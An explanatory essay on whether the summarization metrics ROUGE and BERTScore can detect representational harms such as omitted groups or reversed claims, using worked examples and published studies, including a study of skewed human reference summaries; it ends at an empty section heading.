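# Whether ROUGE and BERTScore can detect representational harms in generated summaries

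## What do ROUGE, BERTScore and "representational harm" mean?

ROUGE and BERTScore are automatic metrics for machine-written text. Each compares a computer-generated text with another text, usually written by a person, and returns a score that rises with their similarity. Researchers who build summarization systems use these scores to decide which system is better. "Representational harm" is a term from the study of fairness in computing for harm caused by the way a system portrays a group of people, or by its failure to portray them at all. Summaries can cause this harm because they often portray people. A news digest describes politicians, suspects and victims, and a digest of tweets or product reviews represents everyone who wrote one. If ROUGE and BERTScore fell when a summary treated some of those people badly, developers could use scores they already compute to detect the problem.

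### How a summary gets its score

In the usual set-up, a system summarizes a source, which may be one article or several thousand tweets. A program then measures how closely this candidate summary matches reference summaries of the same source written by one or more people. The developers repeat this over a test collection, average the results and prefer the system with the highest average. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* that this procedure assumes a homogeneous source, where the only task is to find the information worth keeping. Social media seldom fits that assumption, because different groups of users often hold very different opinions on the same event.

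ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a candidate summary shares with a reference summary. Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* (2004) to save labour. Even simple manual judging at the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a summarizer evaluation sponsored by the US standards agency NIST, would take more than 3,000 hours.

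Lin then tested whether ROUGE agreed with human judges. In the conference's 2001 to 2003 rounds, judges had estimated how much of the content of a single human-written summary each candidate summary covered. Lin correlated each system's average ROUGE score with its average score from the judges. For 100-word summaries of single documents, the ROUGE variant that counts shared pairs of adjacent words reached a correlation of 0.84 on the 2001 data and 0.99 on the 2002 data, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For summaries of several documents, the same variant's correlations were lower, at 0.55, 0.83 and 0.69 in the three years. Lin suspected that small samples explained some of the instability, and called achieving high correlation on multi-document summaries an open research topic. These weaker results are more relevant to questions of representation, because a summary of several documents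 has to fit many people's views into a small space.

Counting shared words gives no credit for paraphrase, which is the problem BERTScore addresses. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give the example of the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". Two older word-matching metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference. BERTScore instead represents each word by a vector from a language model such as BERT, so a word can match a different word of similar meaning.

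Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 machine translation and image captioning systems, none of which was a summarizer. They checked how well the score agreed with human ratings, both of whole translation systems and of single sentences, and how often it ranked the same system first out of 100 as the human raters did. BERTScore did better than the existing metrics.

Their designers first validated both metrics by measuring how well the scores agreed with human ratings of content or quality. Nobody asked the raters whether a text demeaned or ignored anyone, so the correlations don't show whether the metrics can detect harm. Some fairness researchers use the scores only to measure quality. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, studied how 13 language models summarize news from left, centre and right outlets. They used ROUGE and BERTScore to check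 that the summaries were good enough to study, and five other measures to assess fairness. They had no reference summaries, so they compared each generated summary with the source articles.

### Representational harm and its forms in summaries

The term "representational harm" goes back to a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*, by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. They distinguished it from allocational harm, in which a system unfairly deprives members of a group of a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), by Katzman, Wang and colleagues including Barocas and Wallach, describes representational harm as an effect on what people believe about a group and, through those beliefs, on the group's standing in society. On this account, representational harm is done to a group, so a system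 that imposes a label on one person who would have chosen another causes an individual harm, though a pattern of such labels can add up to a representational one.

According to *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a system causes representational harm when it portrays some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many never stated which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why. Some papers justified studying stereotypes by pointing to unfair hiring that might follow, usually without measuring it. Blodgett and colleagues objected that representational harms are harmful in their own right, because language is one way a society passes on beliefs about who ranks above whom.

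Finer classifications vary. Katzman and colleagues, who worked on systems that label images, list reifying (treating fluid social categories as natural and fixed), stereotyping, demeaning and erasing. An earlier list of Crawford's, which *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reproduces, has stereotyping, under-representation, denigration, failures of recognition and "ex-nomination". That last word means treating one group as the norm that needs no name, as in a text that speaks of "politicians" and "female politicians". In summaries, the harm mostly takes four forms:

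- Omission of a group's views. In tweets about the allergy drug Claritin that Dash and colleagues used, women mentioned heart palpitations and shortness of breath and men did not, so a summary that quoted only men would lose those side effects.
- Invented or misattributed facts. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, gave a person in a news article the name Melissa Levin, and a model's summary made her the company's "first female executive", which the model had invented.
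- Stereotyped description. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) has the example of a model that writes "nurse" for a woman and "doctor" for a man in otherwise identical contexts.
- Altered tone or sentiment. The source reports a senator's vote neutrally, and the summary makes it sound like a betrayal.

These forms of harm overlap. The model made up the description "first female executive", which also marks a woman's gender where the same model left a man's unmentioned. The harms can affect people whose words the summary is supposed to pass on, such as the women who are authors in the Claritin example, or people the summary describes, such as Melissa Levin.

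Researchers disagree about whether omitting a group from a summary is a representational harm. Steen and Markert class it as an allocational harm because visibility in the news is a kind of resource. Under Blodgett and colleagues' definition, it can equally be a representational harm, since it can be a failure to recognise that the group exists. A metric would have to detect the same missing sentence either way, so the classification matters little for measurement.

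In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) raise an objection that applies to all four forms. They surveyed existing definitions and criticised nearly all of them for stopping at observable behaviour. They argue that the harm itself lies in changed beliefs and feelings, as when a girl comes to think she must be bad at football or a man stops considering nursing, and they propose measuring such changes with psychological questionnaires. They add that an unflattering association can be accurate and even useful, as when data about who lacks credit helps to design better public policy. If they are right, no score computed from two texts measures representational harm directly. At most, a score can identify the kind of text that tends to cause it, which is still useful, but somebody has to decide beforehand which texts those are.

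Practitioners find representational harms hard to measure. *Gaps Between Research and Practice* reports interviews with 12 people who measure these harms in language-model systems. Eleven raised doubts about whether the available instruments measure what they are supposed to, partly because definitions of the harm conflict. Nine said that measuring representational harms takes more and different information than measuring other harms, such as privacy violations.

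### How much representation is enough?

A group is under-represented if it gets less of a summary than it should. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) describes the two usual standards for how much it should get. Equal representation requires the same number of textual units, such as tweets or sentences, from every group. Proportional representation requires each group's share of the summary to match its share of the source.

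Proportional and equal representation can produce very different summaries. Dash and colleagues used a set of 2,120 tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, of which 61.74% favoured the Republicans, 31.04% favoured the Democrats and 7.22% were neutral. A proportional summary of 100 tweets would contain 62 pro-Republican, 31 pro-Democratic and 7 neutral tweets. An equal one would contain 33 or 34 of each, giving neutral tweets more than four times their share of the source.

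*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) expresses the same choice mathematically. Here *p<sub>x</sub>* is the distribution of groups in the source, *p<sub>y</sub>* is their distribution in the summary and *r* is the number of groups. Proportional representation, called "ratio fairness" in the paper, means *p<sub>y</sub>* = *p<sub>x</sub>*. Equal representation means *p<sub>y</sub>* = (1/*r*, …, 1/*r*), regardless of the distribution in the source. Users can also set their own target. The paper's experiments use the proportional target, on the grounds that a summary should compress the source and keep its distribution.

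The terminology is confusing to newcomers. *MODS* (2025), which concerns summaries of documents that take opposite sides on a yes-or-no question, calls an equal split between the sides "fairness" and a split that matches the source "faithfulness". It treats fairness as more important. That seems sensible for a reader who wants to hear both sides of a debate, but strange for one who wants to know what most customers thought of a product. Huang and colleagues report both measures instead of choosing one.

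*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) measures fairness by coverage, which is how much of the relevant source content a summary includes, rather than by shares of text. Its instructions to human raters give the example of a summary that mentions 80% of the distinct negative opinions in a set of reviews and 50% of the distinct positive ones. That summary leans negative, however many words it gives each side. The difference between the two measures matters when opinions repeat, because one sentence can cover the praise of forty reviewers who all like the camera. The paper also scored summaries by proportional representation and got very different results.

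Steen and Markert reject the demand for equal outcomes, at least for news. A model that gives every group equal space has to counteract any imbalance in the source, which they consider incompatible with faithfulness, the requirement that a summary say only what its source supports. They ask instead that the summary not *amplify* the source's bias. For mentions of people, this means that the probability that a person in the source also appears in the summary should be the same for every group.

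Suppose a news article about a board meeting names eight men and two women. Four of the men argue over a merger, and the other six people appear only in the attendance list. A summary with room for four names gives the four who argued. Women are under-represented by both the equal standard, which would require two women among the four, and the proportional standard, which would require about one. The summary may still be unbiased by Steen and Markert's standard, because it names the four men for what they did. If the same model would have named four women had women done the arguing, then gender played no part in the selection. Replacing one of the four men with a woman who said nothing would satisfy the proportional standard but give a worse account of the meeting.

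Much of this dispute arises because the two sides have different material in mind. Dash and colleagues summarized tweets from different groups of people and judged the groups' tweets to be of comparable quality, so there is no obvious reason for an algorithm to favour one group. People in a news story are not interchangeable in that way. Steen and Markert do not claim that their definitions are universal, and their standard has the drawback that a faithful summary of a slanted article will be slanted too. They make an exception for people the model has invented, asking for equal shares across groups because there is no source to be faithful to.

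### Three senses of "detect"

A claim that a metric "detects" representational harm can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

*Ranking*, the least demanding, means giving a harmful summary a lower score than a harmless summary of the same source. *Flagging* means identifying a single summary as harmful from its score alone. A publisher who wants to stop bad summaries before they go out needs flagging. *Revealing a gap* means showing, across many summaries, that the average score for one group of people, or for sources about them, differs from the average for another group by more than chance would explain. An auditor who suspects that a system treats groups differently would look for such a gap.

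Suppose that leaving out a minority's view lowers a summary's score from 0.42 to 0.40. The metric has ranked the two versions correctly. But if harmless summaries of other sources score anywhere between 0.25 and 0.55, no threshold would catch the harmful summary without also flagging many harmless ones. Across a thousand sources, a consistent difference of 0.02 might still show up clearly as a gap, but the gap would need interpreting, because articles about one group may be harder to summarize.

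Lin calculated correlations using each system's average score. A metric can rank systems well by their averages and still misjudge many individual summaries, so good agreement at the system level doesn't show that the metric can flag poor summaries, even when quality is the only concern.

Some fairness researchers measure single summaries and collections of summaries separately. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses Equal Coverage for a single summary and Coverage Parity for a whole corpus. Equal Coverage estimates the probability that the summary covers each source document, subtracts the average over all the documents, and averages these differences within each group. The score is based on the absolute values of the group averages, and is zero when every group's documents have the same chance of coverage. Both measures are necessary because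 biases in individual summaries can cancel out across a corpus. A system that favours the positive reviews of one phone and the negative reviews of the next produces lopsided summaries, but may show no gap between positive and negative reviewers over the full collection.

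## Which changes to a summary move the scores, and which do not?

ROUGE and BERTScore each match the words in a summary with those in a reference summary. How each score does this determines how far it falls when a summary leaves out a group of people or misreports what they said.

### How ROUGE counts shared words

Suppose the reference has *m* words and the candidate has *n*. ROUGE-1 counts the words they share. If a word occurs several times, the smaller of its two counts applies, so a candidate gains nothing by repeating "bus" ten times. With *M* as the total number of matches, the scores are:

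- Precision = *M*/*n*, the share of the candidate's words that match the reference.
- Recall = *M*/*m*, the share of the reference's words that match the candidate.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2*M*/(*m* + *n*).

ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to pairs of adjacent words. A text of *n* words has *n* − 1 such pairs. ROUGE-L replaces *M* with the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Lin named ROUGE for recall, but researchers now usually report F1, which also penalises padding.

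Here is a constructed example. The reference summary is:

> Residents welcomed the new bus route but disabled riders said the stops are unsafe

Candidate A is:

> Most people liked the new route though disabled passengers called its stops dangerous

Candidate B is:

> Residents welcomed the new bus route but riders said the stops are safe

A is the better summary because it keeps both opinions and attributes the complaint to the people who made it, although "most people" is vague. B erases the disabled riders and reverses their complaint.

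The reference has 14 words and each candidate has 13. Candidate A shares five words with the reference ("the", "new", "route", "disabled" and "stops"), so its ROUGE-1 precision is 5/13, its recall is 5/14 and its F1 is 0.37. Candidate B shares 12 words, which gives an F1 of 0.89. The difference is larger on ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of adjacent words. A shares only "the new" and gets 0.08, while B shares 10 of its 12 pairs and gets 0.80.

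Other edits to the reference show which changes matter to ROUGE:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Reference cut off after "route" | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Reference with "locals" for "residents" | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Reference with "safe" for "unsafe" | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Reference without "new" | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
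| Reference without "disabled" | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

All three variants give the same score to replacing "residents" with "locals", which is harmless, and replacing "unsafe" with "safe", which turns a complaint into praise. Dropping "disabled" lowers the score exactly as much as dropping "new". A candidate that stops after "route", omitting the complaint, still scores well above A.

Some versions of ROUGE leave out very common words, but this helps only a little here. Without "the", "but", "are", "most", "though" and "its", B's ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.84 and A's is 0.42.

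### How BERTScore matches similar words

BERTScore replaces ROUGE's yes-or-no matches with degrees of similarity. The calculation has four steps:

1. A language model such as BERT converts each word of both texts into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector is contextual, meaning that it depends on the rest of the sentence, so "stops" in "the bus stops are unsafe" has a different vector from "stops" in "the rain stops". The model splits unfamiliar words into pieces, and each piece counts separately.
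2. The program computes the cosine similarity of every reference word with every candidate word. For vectors **r** and **s** this is **r**·**s** / (‖**r**‖ ‖**s**‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
3. Each word is matched greedily: the program pairs it with the most similar word in the other text, even if another word already has that partner.
4. The program averages the similarities of these best matches.

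If **r**<sub>*i*</sub> are the reference vectors and **s**<sub>*j*</sub> the candidate vectors, the formulas are:

- Recall = (1/*m*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> cos(**r**<sub>*i*</sub>, **s**<sub>*j*</sub>)
- Precision = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> max<sub>*i*</sub> cos(**r**<sub>*i*</sub>, **s**<sub>*j*</sub>)

BERTScore's F1 combines precision and recall. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for general use, but recall may be better for finding omissions. In an experiment on shortened sentences and short paragraphs, they compared the scores with human ratings of how much of the original meaning survived. Recall had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratings, F1 0.58, ROUGE-L 0.51 and precision 0.36.

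When there are several reference summaries, BERTScore compares the candidate with each one and keeps the highest score, which can hide an omission. If three of four references mention disabled riders, a candidate identical to the fourth still gets a perfect score.

BERTScore users can also give rare words more weight. A word's weight is its inverse document frequency, the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain it. If "disabled" occurs in five of 1,000 references and "she" in 200, their weights are 5.3 and 1.6, using natural logarithms. With this weighting, dropping a rarely mentioned group would lower the score more, but changing a pronoun or losing a "not" would lower it relatively less. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting clearly helped with image captions but made little consistent difference in translation, so they left it out of most of their experiments.

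Baseline rescaling, an optional last step, makes BERTScores easier to read. Raw scores cluster near the top of the scale, even for unrelated texts. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired a million random sentences, took the average score *b*, and converted each raw score *x* to (*x* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). Unrelated sentences then score about 0 and identical ones score 1, but the order of the scores stays the same. Rescaling lowered one German-to-English translation system's F1 from 0.943 to 0.664, which implies a baseline of about 0.83.

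### Why one changed word costs so little

ROUGE gives candidate A no credit for "liked", "passengers" and "dangerous", although each has a close counterpart in the reference. BERTScore gives partial credit for all three, so A should score much closer to B than it does under ROUGE.

The same partial credit also reduces the penalty for B's errors. BERT learns its vectors largely by predicting hidden words from the words around them. Both "safe" and "unsafe" fit naturally after "the stops are", and "he" and "she" fit in most of the same sentences. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, even when they mean opposite things or refer to different people. (The vectors can also carry stereotyped preferences, which is a separate fault.)

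BERTScore then averages over tokens, which shrinks any difference that remains. Suppose a candidate repeats the 14-word reference but replaces "unsafe" with "safe", and the best match score for "unsafe" falls from 1.0 to 0.8. If the other matches stay at 1.0, BERTScore recall falls by 0.2/14, or 0.014. ROUGE-1 recall falls by 1/14, or 0.071, for the same edit, five times as much. In a 100-word summary, the BERTScore drop would be 0.002.

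Changing one word also alters the vectors of its neighbours, so the other matches would fall below 1.0 too, adding to the drop. However, the assumed fall for "unsafe" is probably too large, because a best match of 0.8 is slightly below the baseline of 0.83, the average for unrelated sentences. Rescaling would turn the drop of 0.014 into about 0.085, but it would magnify harmless differences by the same factor of six.

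When a summary omits the word "disabled" from the reference, that word scores zero in ROUGE. BERTScore matches it with the most similar word in the summary, perhaps "riders", whose vector may be fairly close. BERTScore's precision hardly changes, because the summary's remaining words all have good matches in the reference. BERTScore can therefore be less sensitive than ROUGE to the loss of a single word that identifies a group.

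Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English machine translations by how similar each was to its human reference. One ranking used human ratings and another used BERTScore.

| Change from reference to translation | Human rank | BERTScore rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge of "the German language" becomes lack of knowledge of "English" | 558 | 131 |
| "Monday night" becomes "the night of Tuesday" | 413 | 135 |
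| "They got nothing" becomes "You got nothing" | 428 | 174 |
| "The majority of staff are men" becomes "the men predominate among the staff" | 77 | 525 |

The sentence about German describes an obstacle to finding work, so the error changes who faces that obstacle. Human raters ranked the sentence almost last, but its BERTScore placed it in the top quarter. The sentence about male staff keeps its meaning, but its BERTScore placed it near the bottom. Zhang and colleagues picked these examples because the rankings disagreed sharply, so the examples show what kinds of error occur but not how often. The researchers concluded that BERTScore has difficulty detecting factual errors.

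BERTScore does better than ROUGE when an edit rearranges words. "The officer accused the suspect" and "the suspect accused the officer" contain the same words, so ROUGE-1 gives the pair a perfect 1.0, while ROUGE-2 gives it 0.75 and ROUGE-L 0.60. BERTScore's contextual vectors can reflect the difference because the words around "officer" have changed.

Zhang and colleagues tested this ability by measuring how often a pair of questions with the same meaning scored higher than a pair with different meanings, where 0.5 is chance. On ordinary questions, ROUGE-L reached 0.740 and BERTScore 0.761. On pairs made by swapping words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", ROUGE-L fell to 0.536 and BERTScore only to 0.685. A BERT model trained on such swaps reached 0.831. BERT can therefore recover a good deal of information about who did what, but BERTScore's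 simple matching uses only part of it.

### Shared topics and shared information

A high score could mean that two summaries say the same thing or merely that they discuss the same subject. Deutsch and Roth (2020) tried to separate these explanations in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*. They noticed that ROUGE-1 and BERTScore can both be written as a set of weighted links between words in the reference and words in the candidate. Each link's weight is 1 for ROUGE and the cosine similarity for BERTScore. The total weight determines the score, so researchers can check what kinds of links contribute to it.

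Deutsch and Roth used news summaries from the 2008 and 2009 rounds of the Text Analysis Conference, the successor to the Document Understanding Conference that supplied Lin's data. The 2008 set has 48 groups of about ten articles, with four human references and 58 machine summaries per group. Annotators had already marked the summaries by the Pyramid Method, in which a person divides each text into small units of meaning and records where the same unit occurs in another text. Deutsch and Roth calculated what share of each metric's total weight came from matches between words in the same unit.

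On average, only 25% of a summary's ROUGE score and 15% of its BERTScore came from links between words in phrases that expressed the same information. The ROUGE figure is an upper bound, because a repeated word can be linked in several ways and the calculation used the one that gave the highest share.

They next sorted the links by grammar. They counted nouns, verbs, adjectives, names and similar words as signs of the topic. They counted a link as information only if a verb matched together with its subject, its object or both, as when "residents welcomed" occurs in both texts. On the 2008 data, topic words accounted for 70.6% of ROUGE and 57.9% of BERTScore, while information accounted for 2.2% and 0.9%. Common function words such as "the" accounted for 54.6% and 32.4%. The categories overlap, so the figures do not add up to 100%. Results were similar for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail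 articles, with information accounting for 6.7% of ROUGE and 3.2% of BERTScore.

These percentages make the metrics look worse than they are, because they are shares of the score, not of the differences between scores. If "the" adds roughly the same amount to every summary's score, it does not affect which summary scores higher. The information category is also narrow. Words that identify a group are often adjectives, so the analysis counts them as topic words. Deutsch and Roth acknowledge that the category misses the nationality in "the Turkish journalist", and it would miss "disabled" in "disabled riders" for the same reason.

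Across individual summaries, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.59 with the Pyramid score, a manual measure of shared information. Summaries that contain more of the reference's information therefore tend to get higher ROUGE scores. BERTScore tolerates paraphrase, but its correlation with the Pyramid score was also 0.59, so it tracked shared information no better than word counting did on this data. It correlated more strongly with ROUGE-1, at 0.74.

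ROUGE can agree well with human judges, as it did in Lin's tests, without measuring what summaries say about anyone, because systems that cover the right topics also tend to produce better summaries. Deutsch and Roth scored summaries only by the words in their noun phrases, which reveal what a text is about but very little of what happened. Across whole systems, this crude score had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of how well summaries met a request for information, compared with 0.80 for full ROUGE. B covers the right topics, so a score like this could miss the fault in what it says about them.

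Deutsch and Roth propose computing precision and recall separately for each grammatical category, including the verb combinations. This measure detects real differences in content between systems, but it would not help with the bus route. B scores well on verbs and subjects because it reproduces "residents welcomed" and "riders said", while A's "people liked" and "passengers called" do not match under ROUGE's exact-word rule. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) proposes turning the reference into questions and checking whether they can be answered from the candidate. A question like "Who said the stops are unsafe?" would expose the fault, because it can be answered from A but not from B.

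### Bad summaries that share the reference's wording

B scores well on ROUGE largely because it reuses the reference's wording. If BERTScore measured meaning, it should score A higher, since A agrees with the reference in substance despite its different wording. No formula can settle which candidate would score higher, because that depends on the vectors. However, in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, Hanna and Bojar (2021) ran tests with the same structure on translations.

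One study examined whether BERTScore meets three conditions: correct translations of the same sentence should score near the maximum when compared with each other, incorrect translations should score lower, and worse translations should score lower than better ones. There was reason for doubt because earlier research had found BERT unreliable with negation, antonyms, names and numbers.

The most relevant test used German sentences that each had a faulty machine translation and two correct English translations. One correct version was a person's correction of the machine translation, so it shared much of the faulty version's wording. A translator wrote the other directly from the German. Hanna and Bojar used each correct version in turn as the reference and checked whether BERTScore gave a higher score to the other correct version than to the faulty one.

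With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore chose correctly in at least 97% of cases for every type of error. With the corrected machine translation as the reference, it chose correctly in 46.3% of cases where the faulty translation left something out, 46.2% where it had a wrong word and 44.4% where it had words in the wrong order, all below the 50% expected by chance. Only untranslated words remained fairly easy to detect, at 72.7%. BLEU, an older metric that counts shared word sequences much as ROUGE does, chose correctly in less than 13% of cases for every type.

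The difficult version of the test resembles the choice between A and B. About half the time, BERTScore gives a higher score to a faulty text that shares the reference's wording than to a correct text that does not. Many of the errors were minor, though, and a reader might reasonably think that a translation with one wrong ending is closer to the reference than a free rewording. So the test does not prove that BERTScore would fail as often on reversals as serious as B's.

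Hanna and Bojar also tested sentences grouped by the linguistic difficulty they contained. BERTScore gave the correct translation the higher score in 75.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. It did so in every case involving an ambiguous word, where a mistake usually produces an obviously wrong word. The figure fell to 42.9% for function words, the small grammatical words such as "or" and "not", although some of these categories contained very few examples. Such words can matter a great deal in a description of a person, since dropping one can turn "she was not charged" into "she was charged".

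Hanna and Bojar's most favourable results for BERTScore came from essays by people learning English. Eleven annotators had independently corrected each sentence, so Hanna and Bojar could use one annotator's correction as the reference and compare it with another's version in which some errors remained. Sentences with one remaining error had an average BERTScore of 0.841, compared with 0.850 for the same sentences fully corrected. With five errors, the averages were 0.812 and 0.821. The sentences with errors always scored lower on average, so BERTScore did respond to small mistakes.

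These differences are far too small to flag an individual text. The learners' sentences averaged 0.812 even with five errors left in them, while pairs of correct translations in the German test averaged only 0.587. A threshold strict enough to reject the faulty sentences would reject most of the correct translations too. Hanna and Bojar attribute the difference to style, because the essay versions were all edits of one sentence and the translations were written independently. They suggest that BERTScore is better suited to comparing very different systems than to comparing closely related systems or several outputs of one system. An auditor who changes a name or description and looks for small changes in the output would be making the last kind of comparison.

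Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested a more extreme case of shared wording on summaries. They took 500 random examples from XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence human summaries. For each article, a language model wrote a distractor, a text of a set length that reused the article's distinctive words and names but was meant to convey none of its topic, events or claims. They scored the human summary and the distractor, and counted a failure whenever the distractor scored at least as high as the summary.

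BERTScore failed on 64% of the examples. On average, it scored the distractors 0.691 and the human summaries 0.649. BARTScore, which measures how probable a language model finds one text given another, failed on 20%. A test based on word overlap alone was bound to favour the distractors, because their writer was told to reuse as many of the article's words as possible. BERTScore's contextual vectors were meant to prevent this mistake, but in most cases they did not.

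The 64% figure apparently comes from comparing summaries with the article, since a human summary compared with itself would score 1.0, not the average of 0.649. Summaries are usually compared with a human reference, which is short and may share few words with such a distractor. The result therefore applies more directly to studies that score summaries against their sources, as Huang and colleagues did in their study of political news. The distractors were also artificial, since real summarizers seldom use an article's vocabulary to talk about something else. They are more likely to produce something like B, which omits a group and reverses a claim but is otherwise faithful. Those errors are harder to detect because much more of the summary's meaning is correct.

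A newer language model might supply better vectors, but other tests by Rizwan and colleagues suggest that it would not remove the problem. They gave sets of three sentences to recent models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and models trained specifically to measure similarity. Each set contained an original, a paraphrase and a sentence with similar wording but a different meaning. A model passed if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the vector for the third sentence. The tests compared vectors for whole sentences, so they did not use BERTScore's word-by-word matching.

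The specialised similarity models were almost perfect when the third sentence named a different person or thing. They struggled when it changed an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as whether a child is holding a spoon and looking at a cupcake or the other way round. Summaries can misportray people in the same ways, by changing an attribute such as "disabled" or "unsafe", or a relation such as who accused whom.

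## What happens when the reference summary is itself skewed?

The reference in the bus-route example mentioned the disabled riders, so a summary that dropped them lost at least a little of its score. Real references often leave people out. When they do, a summary with the same omission doesn't lose any similarity score for it, and a summary that includes the missing people may score lower.

Suppose the person who wrote the reference overlooked the complaint:

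> Residents welcomed the new bus route and praised its stops

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents welcomed the new bus route | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Residents welcomed the new bus route but disabled riders said the stops are unsafe | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Residents welcomed the new route but disabled riders felt unsafe | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

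The six-word candidate omits the complaint and gets the highest F1. The 14-word candidate reports both opinions and gets an F1 of 0.58. It scores lower only because half of its words have no match in the reference, which reduces its precision. Its recall is higher, at 0.7 compared with 0.6 for the six-word candidate.

Switching to recall helps little. The longer candidate scores higher only because of one word, "stops", which the reference uses in praise and the candidate uses in a complaint. If the riders had complained about rude drivers instead, the two candidates would have tied. Recall doesn't penalize a candidate for adding the complaint, which is an improvement, but it doesn't reward the candidate either. Summaries also tend to have a length limit, so adding a clause about one group means cutting something else. The last candidate fits both opinions into ten words, the length of the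 reference, by dropping "bus" and the mention of stops. Its recall is lower than that of the candidate that never mentions disabled riders.

BERTScore has the same weakness, softened by its partial credit for loose matches: "disabled" and "unsafe" would find only poor partners in this reference.

A skewed reference can also distort checks of factual accuracy. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025), a study of demographic bias in automated syntheses of research, used the abstracts of published systematic reviews as references. One of its measures, FactCC, classifies each sentence of a generated summary by whether the reference supports it. A correct statement about older participants would therefore count as unsupported if the abstract omitted it. The study added a Demographic Salience Score to check whether summaries kept demographic content.

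### How often human-written references leave groups out

*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* audits 100 human-written references for sets of Amazon and Yelp reviews. The researchers grouped Amazon reviews by star rating and Yelp reviews by sentiment (positive, neutral or negative), and estimated how much of each summary came from each group. Their main measure, the Binary Unfair Rate (BUR), is the percentage of summaries in which at least one group gets less than 80% of its proportional share. They computed it with three ways of matching a summary to the reviews, and compared the references with summaries by GPT-3.5, a model from 2022–23.

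| Matching method | Amazon, human | Amazon, GPT-3.5 | Yelp, human | Yelp, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 95% | 68% | 68% | 21% |
| BERTScore | 95% | 77% | 53% | 36% |
| BARTScore | 92% | 93% | 56% | 64% |

For every method, more than half of the human references were unfair by this standard. A system that reproduced them exactly would get a perfect ROUGE score but a poor fairness score.

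The Amazon figures look worse than they should because each set has only eight reviews, which can fall into as many as five rating groups. If only one reviewer gave three stars, that review makes up about an eighth of the source, and a 50-word summary needs roughly five words traceable to it. Missing that target for a single group makes the whole summary unfair. The Yelp results, with three groups, are more informative. The human references for Amazon also have identical results for word matching and BERTScore, to two decimal places, on both BUR and a second measure of unfairness. Two such different methods would be unlikely to agree so exactly, so the BERTScore figures may be a copying error. Anyone who wants to rely on them should check them against the version in the proceedings of the 2024 NAACL conference.

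The researchers concluded that the human references were even less fair than GPT-3.5's summaries. This is less certain than their finding that the references were often unfair, because the ranking reverses under BARTScore. Part of the difference may come from the instructions to the human writers, who had to use their own words and could not copy more than five consecutive words from a review. Word matching cannot trace a paraphrase to the group it came from, so it may have made the references look less fair than they were.

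The instructions given to the reference writers also help to explain why the references omit people. Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov (2020) collected the references for *Few-Shot Learning for Opinion Summarization* by hiring three crowd workers for each of 60 products and 100 businesses. They told the workers to reflect the "common opinions" in the reviews. If most reviewers disliked the sound quality, for example, the summary should be negative about it. A writer who followed these instructions would tend to leave out a minority view.

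Two of the published examples show the effect. In one, six of eight reviewers of a medical supplier complain about rude staff, unanswered calls or high prices. The other two praise the service, and one of them thanks an employee for help with difficult paperwork. The reference includes only the complaints. In the other example, seven reviewers love a nail salon and one says it turned a group away over the phone. In the reference, the salon has "the best customer service".

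Neither reference is a bad summary for someone choosing where to go. In a comparison by Bražinskas and colleagues, people preferred the human-written summaries to those from all three automatic systems on every criterion, including how well they matched the overall sentiment of the reviews. Readers who judge overall quality can be satisfied with a summary that fails a test of proportional representation.

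*Unsupervised Opinion Summarization as Copycat-Review Generation* (2019), also by Bražinskas and colleagues, describes an earlier set of Amazon references whose writers also had to phrase each summary as a review, with "This place is expensive" instead of "Users thought this place was expensive". References written this way seldom say who holds an opinion. A candidate that attributes a complaint to disabled customers would therefore lose precision for the attribution as well as for the complaint.

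The skew can also spread from the evaluation into the system. Bražinskas and colleagues trained their summarizer partly on these human summaries and chose its settings by ROUGE-L. The summarizer's summaries of the medical supplier and the nail salon omit the same minority views as the references. Two examples cannot prove that the references caused these omissions, but a developer who selects for similarity to such references has no incentive to correct the omissions.

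### Whose summaries the systems resemble

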